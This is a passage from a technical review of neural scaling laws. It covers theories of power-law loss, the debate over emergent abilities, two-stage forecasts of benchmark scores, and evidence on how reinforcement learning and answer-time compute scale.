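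The power law in loss follows in a few lines. Rank the skills by how often predictions need them, and let the frequency of the k-th skill be proportional to k^−(a+1), for some positive number a. Assume that each token depends on one skill, and that learning a skill lowers the loss by the same amount on every token that needs it. A model that has learned the first n skills still has excess loss on the tokens that need any of the others. Their share is the sum of k^−(a+1) over all k above n, which is close to the integral of the same expression from n to infinity:

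excess loss ∝ n^(−a)/a

With a = 1, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Dividing each by their total, 1.645, gives the share of tokens that need each skill.

| Skills learned | Share of tokens that need the latest skill | Excess loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.006% | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.00006% | 0.061% |

Each tenfold increase in skills leaves about a tenth of the excess loss. On the tokens that need it, the hundredth skill makes all the difference, and the model goes from failing to succeeding in one step. But those are only 6 tokens in 100,000, so the average loss hardly moves. Thousands of such steps look like a smooth curve. (Whether real abilities appear this suddenly is a matter of dispute.)

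Michaud and colleagues built a task that works this way. It had 500 subtasks, and in each one a small network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with a = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, while the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, following a power law.

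The theory also links the curves for model size and data. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the exponent for model size is a. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, rare skills require much more data, and the exponent for data is a/(a+1), which is always smaller than a. The published constants of the 2022 formula come fairly close to this, since 0.34 for model size implies 0.25 for data, and the fitted value was 0.28. The constants that Epoch AI re-fitted from the same runs imply 0.26 for data, far from the fitted value of 0.37, which is also larger than the exponent for model size, contrary to the theory.

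The evidence from real language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across a family of models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. The researchers attribute this to most tokens depending on many skills, but they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

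Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped the ones that would change its weights in similar ways during training. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, while the model's scaling curve implied −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but isn't a strong test of it.

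If the theory is right, the curve continues for as long as the list of skills useful for predicting the training text continues in the same proportions. This condition does not cover skills that would never help to predict any of that text.

### The statistics of language

Linguists knew of power laws in text long before neural networks. Zipf's law says that the k-th most common word in a text appears with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. Each additional word of context makes the next word slightly more predictable, and Hilberg's hypothesis, from around 1990, is that this benefit shrinks as a power law without ever reaching zero. If so, the total information in a text of t words has two parts, one that grows in proportion to t and one that grows as t raised to a power below 1. Estimates with a compression program put that power at about 0.8, with little difference between languages.

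In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) proved, under stated assumptions, that Zipf's law leads to a law for vocabulary growth, which leads to Hilberg's hypothesis, which in turn limits how fast loss can fall. Dębowski illustrates this with an artificial source of text in which every statement names a numbered fact and gives its value, yes or no. Some facts come up often and others rarely, as in Zipf's law. A reader can't predict a fact's value at its first mention, but can from then on. However much text the reader has seen, some statements still name new facts, but the share that do shrinks as a power law.

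This artificial source is mathematically the same as the skill model, with facts in place of skills, so the two theories do not independently support each other. If Hilberg's exponent is 0.8, the source has loss exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for model size. For text in general, Dębowski proves only that the exponents cannot exceed these values. Kaplan and colleagues measured exponents within these limits, at 0.095 and 0.076. The exponents published in 2022 are above them, at 0.28 and 0.34, which suggests that 0.8 is too high or that some assumption fails for real text and models.

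Early in 2026, a theory matched measured exponents without adjusting any constant to the scaling curve. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from two measurements. One is how fast uncertainty about the next token falls with context length n, described as n^(−g). The other is how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, described as n^(−c).

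A model can use a distant token only if its training text is large enough for the correlation to stand out from chance. Chance fluctuations shrink as 1/√D, where D is the number of training tokens. The usable context is therefore the distance at which n^(−c) equals 1/√D, which is D^(1/(2c)). Putting this length into n^(−g) gives

excess loss ∝ D^(−g/(2c))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, g is 0.325 and c is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. With ten times the text, the model can use a context about 3.7 times as long, and its excess loss falls by about 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agreed, within the margins of error, with the loss of small models the team trained from scratch.

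The agreement is impressive, but there are some reservations. There are too many possible contexts to measure g by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained models. Several architectures gave nearly the same value, which suggests that g is a property of the text. The theory also assumes that a model quickly makes good use of whatever context it can detect, and the team expects shallow networks to fail at this. The usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens with contexts above 100,000. In the Wikipedia text, the slope of the correlations changes beyond about 32 tokens, so the theory implies that the slope of the loss curve should also change once models have enough data to use longer contexts.

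### Power laws from a graph that has none

The skill and linguistic theories both trace the power law in loss to a power law in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (January 2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov tested whether a power law in the data is necessary. They trained small transformers on random walks over a graph of 8,192 points joined by 53,292 randomly placed lines. Each step of a walk followed one of the lines from the current point, chosen with equal probability, and the model had to predict the next point.

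Such data have no common and rare words in Zipf's sense, because all the points have similar numbers of lines. Correlations along the walk decay exponentially, much faster than a power law. The loss still fell as a power law towards a floor, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. A power law fitted the results better than an exponential curve, with about a seventh of the squared error for model size and about a twenty-fourth for data.

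This rules out the claim that power laws in loss require power laws in the data. It is also a problem for the geometric theory, because the points have no natural distance between them and so no obvious space to divide. Barkeshli and colleagues consider that theory inapplicable here. The variance-limited explanation holds up better, because a program that counted how often each point followed every other point would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D on any graph. But that gives an exponent of 1 for data, and the transformers' exponent was 0.75.

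The structure of language may still matter to language models, whose exponents are much smaller than those in the graph experiment. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the exponent for model size depends on the kind of text. It was 0.98 on artificial text generated from the frequencies of word pairs, 0.55 on text generated by a one-layer transformer, and between 0.35 and 0.50 on real text, depending on the training setup. The exponent for the amount of data changed much less. Power laws may therefore be a common result of training on sequences, with the structure of the data determining how steep they are.

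The graph results also required a careful search for good training settings, and the fitted exponents changed with the range of points included in the fit. Barkeshli and colleagues raise the possibility that ideal training at every size would remove the power law for model size, because small models often fail to learn things they could represent. In that case, part of the regularity would come from current training methods.

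### How much the theories predict

Reviews from 2026 treat the question as open. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, call the structure of data a leading hypothesis, but warn that the exponents may not be universal and the power-law form itself may be an artefact of overly constrained fits. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a scaling law can summarise results "without giving a complete causal mechanism".

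Theories based on dividing a space, learning ranked skills, or detecting distant correlations all predict a power law, so a straight line on logarithmic axes is little evidence for any one of them. Predicting the exponents is a harder test, and so far the theories have passed it only on artificial tasks and with small models trained on modest collections of text. None of the theories implies that the curve will stop at today's scale, but in each of them, whether it continues depends on features of the data that nobody has measured far beyond that scale.

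The theories also don't predict where the floor lies. In each, it is a quantity that has to be measured, such as the randomness left in text after a reader has used all possible context. The two fits of the 2022 formula show how poorly loss curves determine it.

Only the skill theory has definite implications for abilities. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast when a capability will appear by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. That would require a list of a large model's skills and their frequencies, but Michaud and colleagues searched for skills using only 10,000 tokens and a model with 19 million parameters.

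## Predicting task performance before a model is trained

Researchers have no list of the skills that lower a model's loss, so they mostly try to forecast abilities the way they forecast loss, by extending a curve from small models to a larger one. In 2022 this looked hopeless for many of the most interesting tasks, because the small models scored no better than chance and so showed no trend to extend.

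### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples from earlier work. Typically, scores stay near chance while training compute grows many times over, then rise well above chance. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations, when the score jumped. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer scored about as well as random guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored far better.

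The threshold depends on more than scale, and Wei and colleagues warned that better training data could lower it. They also described a case where flat performance across model sizes was misleading. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general kind, later beat chance with about eight times GPT-3's compute.

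### A matter of scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jump often comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the scorer gives a point only if every step is right. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of a point is p^L. For a task of 30 steps:

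| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily from row to row. The chance of a correct answer stays near zero and then rises quickly, although both columns describe the same models. A short test makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, the model in the top row has an 88% chance of getting none right, in which case a researcher would record that it can't do the task at all.

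Schaeffer and his co-authors tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored, using GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump disappeared and the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives a point only for an exact match with the expected text, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. The team also produced jumps on purpose. Image classifiers that improved gradually with size seemed to leap when they earned a point only for getting several images right in a row.

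Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks where scores jumped as models grew, they found that loss on the correct answer was already falling among the smaller models, whose scores were still flat. But they thought the scoring method explained the jumps only partly, at best, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a series of steps right.

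The reply shows that a jump in a score doesn't prove a jump in the model's ability, but it is less useful for forecasting. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that it doesn't explain how to predict which measures will jump, or when. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Wei's answer that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Similarly, a program with 29 correct steps out of 30 is of little use to someone who needs it to work.

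Strict scoring, which counts an answer as correct only if every step is right, magnifies forecasting errors. Suppose a smooth curve predicts an accuracy of 0.95 per step on a 30-step task, and the true figure is between 0.94 and 0.96. The chance of a fully correct answer is then between 16% and 29%.

Some jumps in performance remain when the scoring is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) re-scored two sets of exam questions with two continuous measures, the probability that models gave the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. Both measures still began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain value. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a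 transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, however it is scored. Schaeffer and his co-authors had allowed for such cases, claiming only that some of the reported abilities were artefacts.

### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI attempted a forecast of this kind for GPT-4, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the design. The loss forecast concerned code from OpenAI's own codebase, which was not in the training data, and the researchers made it shortly after the run began without using any partial results. They also forecast an ability, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The test was HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work, and the researchers fitted

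−(average of the logarithm of the pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are fitted constants. On a logarithmic scale, going from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 counts for as much as going from one in ten to success every time. The measure therefore picks up progress in small models that an ordinary score would round down to zero.

One reason to expect this formula to work is that the logarithm of the chance of producing a whole answer is minus the sum of the losses on its tokens. If those losses fall towards zero as a power law, the left-hand side does too. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a similar law, with model size in place of compute. It assumes that the loss on every token of the answer has a floor near zero, that all these losses fall at the same rate, and that one wording of the answer is much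 more likely than the others.

OpenAI's researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. They recorded their predictions of GPT-4's performance before its training finished. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the one they plotted, was very accurate. The others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

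OpenAI made this prediction in advance, over a thousandfold range of compute. But the method only works on problems that each of the smaller models solves at least once in many attempts, because otherwise nobody can estimate a pass rate. The test therefore left out the problems that came closest to requiring a new ability. OpenAI's researchers wrote that some capabilities remain hard to predict. Their example was Hindsight Neglect, a task on which larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

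### From compute to loss to score

Most later forecasts work in two stages. Researchers first predict a model's loss on the correct answers to a test, and then convert that loss into a score. An S-shaped curve does the conversion:

score = b + a/(1 + e^(k(loss − L₀)))

Here b is roughly the score from guessing, a + b is the maximum score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets how steeply the score rises. The curve can describe a sudden improvement in the score even when the loss falls smoothly. Researchers need to know L₀ to predict such an improvement, but small models that all score near chance provide almost no information about its value.

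Meta used this method for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the team trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly 4,000 times the top of that range. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low. The team fitted the first curve to the small models alone. For the second curve, which converts loss to score, it added its older Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute than the small ones. This conversion therefore required less extrapolation than the gap in compute suggests.

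*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a fuller test of the method. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. The team trained 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with the same architecture and data mix as the targets. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets. For the first stage, the team fitted the 2022 loss formula to each task separately.

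On four of eight multiple-choice tasks, including MMLU, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points for both target models. The average error over all eight was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger one. Predicting scores directly from model size and data, without first predicting loss, gave average errors above 30 points. Loss is therefore a useful intermediate step, at least when the training recipe stays the same.

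The choice of loss also affects accuracy. Meta had predicted ARC Challenge well, but here it had the worst forecast of the eight tasks, with a relative error of about 17%. Loss on ordinary web text predicted performance on that task better than loss on the answers did. Bhagia and colleagues could partly tell in advance which tasks would be hard to forecast, because forecasts tended to be poor when a small model's loss on the task fluctuated near the end of training. They had already left two tasks out of the main set because the measurements were too noisy.

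Two details of their method bear on the older dispute. The team treated the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. They did not use the more familiar format, where the model sees all the options and picks a letter, because in that format the ability appears only at several billion parameters. Changing the format of the same questions can therefore create or remove a jump. The team also added an invented data point with zero loss and a perfect score before fitting the S-curve. Without it, the fit could go wrong on tasks that were too hard for the small models.

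### Why single tasks are hard to predict

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict, even though the answers are short and marking is automatic. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how the regularity of loss disappears when loss is converted into a test score. Across five model families and twelve benchmarks, they measured, question by question, how closely each model's result followed its training compute.

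For about 90% of ARC Challenge questions, the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. Considering only the listed options and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 reduced that share to about 40%. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong reduced it further.

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. If a larger model doubles the probability of the correct answer from 0.02 to 0.04 but raises the probability of one wrong option from 0.01 to 0.05, it will now get the question wrong, even though it has become better at predicting the correct answer. A forecaster would therefore also need a scaling law for the wrong options, which pretraining loss does not provide. The Brier score changes smoothly and had removed jumps in the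 2023 paper, but it was still hard to predict here because it also depends on the wrong options.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a simple function of loss. Scores did so on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

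Small changes in the experiment could move a task from one group to another. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one team's models improved and then got worse, while another team's followed a clean curve. The teams used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

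The text researchers use to measure loss can change how training datasets compare. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two public collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, both sets of models followed the same curve relating loss to task performance when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to perform much better at the same loss. On a test of conversational question answering, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better.

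Lourie and colleagues describe their result as a finding about current practice, and they point out that neural networks were hard to train until people learned how. Their data also came from only two projects. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of the field, reports more encouraging work from 2025, in which pretraining loss matched capability across changes in size, settings, architecture and even tokenizer, provided that the training data stayed the same. That condition matters for inferring abilities from a laboratory's published losses, because laboratories change their data between models.

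### Learning the curves from past runs

If no simple formula fits every task, a neural network might learn from examples how scores change during training. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 144 public training runs, each scored on 66 tasks. The network takes a model's scores so far and the probabilities that model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the model's later scores. For comparison, the researchers also fitted an S-curve for each task that predicts the score from average loss.

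The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-curves, even though the researchers gave the S-curves the true loss at each later point in the run. The table shows average errors for four of the tasks, in percentage points. The first column of errors is for a baseline that always predicts the average score on that task in past runs.

| Task | Past average | S-curve | Neural forecaster |
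|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

On MMLU and BoolQ, predicting performance from the true loss with a fitted S-curve was barely better than repeating the past average. On BoolQ, the neural forecaster did not do well either.

A model's past scores on a task were the best guide to its future score on that task. When Hu and colleagues gave the network only the earlier scores, with no information about loss, it kept about 90% of its advantage over the S-curves. Adding average loss back did not help, but adding the losses on individual tokens did, which suggests that averaging discards information about abilities.

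The network's main limitation is that it predicts the rest of a run from the first 20%, so it cannot predict how a model will do before training starts. It can help a developer decide which runs to continue. Given the early part of two runs, it picked the one that would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curves. It also worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters, although it was trained on data from models no larger than 1 billion. All the tasks had answers that a program could mark right or wrong, and Hu and colleagues note that tasks where a model writes longer text may follow other patterns.

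### Ceilings that move

These forecasts mostly concern models that have only been pretrained, but people use models that have had further training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best score that developers can reach with these further-trained models for a given amount of pretraining compute. They gathered results for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks, then fitted the score that 98% of models with similar compute do not exceed, rather than the average. An S-curve in the logarithm of compute fitted these top scores about as well as a more flexible curve.

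To test whether the ceilings last, the researchers fitted each one to the models of one period and checked it against those of the next three months. On four benchmarks, covering mixed reasoning, graduate-level science, professional knowledge and multi-step stories, the share of new models at or below the ceiling stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a single fixed ceiling that ignored compute was off by only 3.6 points on average over all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The researchers also tested only within the range of compute that the earlier models had covered, so the test covers later models but not larger scale. More impressively, the old ceilings mostly held in a longer check on another 2,400 openly available models, released up to March 2026.

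Competition mathematics was the main exception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, over the period their data covers, the ceiling for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, and from 15% to 52% on the professional knowledge benchmark. Developers now train small models on much more text, so extra pretraining compute may explain part of both increases. But in mathematics the ceiling also rose at fixed pretraining compute. Pretrained models scored well below the ceiling in mathematics and close to it on professional knowledge, so later training accounts for much of the difference between the two benchmarks.

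A forecaster who had the right curve for mathematics in 2024 would therefore have been wrong within a year or two, because developers found better ways to train models after pretraining. The horizontal axis excludes the compute used in that later training, so the study can't separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

### Where the forecasts hold

Forecasts work best for averages across many tasks. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues cite an earlier finding that pooling dozens of benchmarks gives clearer trends than single tasks do. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with six benchmarks. Three underlying factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores between models, but only the largest rose clearly with pretraining compute. More compute seems to improve general ability fairly reliably, while the strengths that distinguish models of the same size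 depend on other things.

Scores on individual tests can also be predicted, but under narrower conditions. The small models must already score measurably better than chance, and the large model must share their data and training recipe. When both conditions hold, the two-stage method can predict scores on many multiple-choice tests to within a few points, even when the large model uses a hundred or more times the compute.

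No one has shown that task performance can be predicted before training for a specific ability that every existing model lacks. Du and colleagues could identify their threshold in pretraining loss only after some models had passed it, and models with the same loss can score differently if their training data differ.

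## Experiments on reinforcement learning and answer-time compute

Developers can use compute for pretraining, for RL, or at answer time. Since 2024, much of the growth in compute has gone to the last two, whose effects a pretraining curve doesn't measure. OpenAI's o3, for instance, reasons far better than its GPT-4o, although the two have about the same pretraining loss. Forecasting ability from compute therefore requires knowing whether RL and longer answers also bring regular gains.

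### Training and search in Hex

The cleanest evidence predates the reasoning models. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied Hex, a game where two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 using AlphaZero, a method that learns a game entirely by playing against itself. The network proposes moves, a search through possible continuations finds better ones, and the network learns from games played using the search. Jones measured strength in Elo, a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning.

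On each board, the best rating stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and leveled off at perfect play. In the rising range, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. The pattern was so steady that results from small boards predicted those from larger ones.

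Jones then varied the amount of search at play time. On the largest board, with ten times the training compute, search could be cut by a factor of about 15 with no loss of strength. At that rate, 100 times the training compute would allow a cut by a factor of about 225, provided there was that much search to remove.

Other researchers found similar curves for Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions in two video-game environments for training runs with up to a hundred times more compute. Elo was much easier to predict than the average game score, so the choice of measure matters here as it does for language models. Games are a favourable case, though, because the rules determine who won and self-play provides unlimited practice, whereas language models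 need problems that someone has written and a program can mark.

### The o1 and o3 charts

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which had learned through RL to write a long chain of thought before answering. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), plots accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, against training compute in one chart and answer-time compute in another. Both compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers. In both charts the points rise in a roughly straight line. This is a log-linear trend, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points.

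The announcement also reports that the model solved more problems with repeated attempts. It solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring program chose among 1,000 answers.

*Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that RL for o3 followed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining, after another tenfold increase in both training compute and reasoning. A chart in the launch video shows AIME accuracy rising through the training of o1 and then of o3. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points out that the presenters did not explain what the horizontal axis measured. It is probably RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 is plotted at about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%, which would be implausible if the axis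 included pretraining.

Figures for other models vary too widely to show how much compute OpenAI used. Epoch AI cites an estimate that RL for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took about 20% as much compute as pretraining. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which was first trained on another model's written reasoning, the share was below 0.01%.

The published charts also cover only one kind of exam. In February 2026, Anthropic's Amodei described log-linear gains across a wide variety of RL tasks, according to a summary of his interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*. That would be much broader evidence, but the remark can't be checked against data.

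### A controlled study

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out the experiment that OpenAI's charts only hint at. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised processor running for an hour), mostly on training a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems and, every 100 training steps, had the model attempt each one 16 times. To the average pass rate they fitted an S-shaped curve:

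pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is RL compute and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B, the efficiency parameter, sets how steeply the curve climbs. Well beyond C_mid, the gap to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to C^(−B). In the largest run B was 1.70, so each doubling of compute in that range closed about 70% of the remaining gap.

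That run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. The team fitted the curve to the first half, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which gave a predicted ceiling of 64.5%. The second half followed the prediction closely and levelled off near 65%. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 1.5 percentage points of one another.

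Only good recipes were this predictable. The team's starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and some methods that looked better with little compute had lower ceilings. Many changes affected only how fast the model approached its ceiling, but others moved the ceiling. In one early recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, though the same change made little difference once the team had combined all its best choices.

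### What a ceiling does to a forecast

As long as loss follows a power law, more compute keeps lowering it at a known rate, so a forecaster mainly needs to know how much compute there will be. If performance follows an S-curve instead, extra compute eventually improves it very little, so the forecaster also needs to know where the ceiling is, and early results may not show that.

The table gives an invented example of a model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 66% and a B of 1.7. The last column is a log-linear trend that fits the first three rows.

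| RL compute, as a multiple of C_mid | S-curve | Log-linear trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 55% | 55% |
| 4 | 62% | 67% |
| 8 | 65% | 80% |
| 16 | 66% | 92% |

A researcher who stopped at twice C_mid could not tell the two apart. One more doubling after the last row would take the log-linear trend past 100%, which is impossible.

Khatri and colleagues had the same difficulty with real data. When they fitted a power law that approaches a ceiling to the first half of their largest run, the estimated ceiling was 100% if they left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours and 74% if they left out the first 5,000. The S-curve gave an estimate of 64.5% in both cases.

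A ceiling of this kind applies to one model, one recipe and one set of problems. Scout had a much higher ceiling than the smaller model and surpassed its performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Letting the smaller model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. So when a run levels off, RL may still improve performance, but only if something other than the length of the run changes. The old curve does not show how much that change will help.

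### Tests from 2026

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to problems of the same kind as the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined other kinds of problems. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics in one run and on mathematics and code in another. They fitted both an S-curve and a log-linear trend to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

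Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear trend, while the mixed run flattened and the S-curve fitted it better. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but much less reliable for coding and planning.

After RL, the models usually solved more mathematics problems on the first attempt, but often fewer than before when allowed 1,024 attempts. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Cheng and colleagues attribute both results to RL making some strategies more common and others rarer. On 240 questions, the trained model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the original, though about 13% of its answers used a strategy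 that had not appeared in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. A smooth curve for first attempts is therefore weak evidence about the range of problems a model can solve at all.

Most groups also can't afford runs long enough to locate a ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that most of its RL runs covered only the early part of the curve. More usefully, it found that pretraining loss strongly predicted a model's score after a given amount of RL, and did so more consistently as that amount grew. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a study of theorem proving, found that its fitted ceiling varied by only 1.1% when the researchers dropped some of the data. They still used the fitted ceiling only to supplement long runs, because nobody can observe the true one.

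### Ord's case against further RL scaling

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford accepts that RL improves models smoothly, but argues that the gains require too much compute to continue for long. One of his arguments, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), is that RL provides far less information per token than pretraining. He estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining. In RL with pass-or-fail tasks, it may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. That result provides at most 1 bit, and only when success and failure are equally likely. A model that already succeeds 90% of the time gets about 0.47 bits.

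| Kind of training | Most information per token |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 3 bits |
| RL on tasks of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 bits |
| RL on tasks of a million tokens | 0.000001 bits |

Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits, that partial credit could carry more information than a pass or fail, and that much of what a model learns from web text is worthless. He guesses that RL produces deep skill in the areas developers train on, with less of the broad improvement that pretraining brought.

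The other argument, from Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses OpenAI's charts. Ord reads each o1 chart as covering a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, AIME accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more answer-time compute, and from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute. The RL slope is roughly half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take about a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. The o3 chart is consistent with this, since accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold range.

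Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord estimates that matching the gain from one such step would take 1,000 times the answer-time compute or a million times the RL compute.

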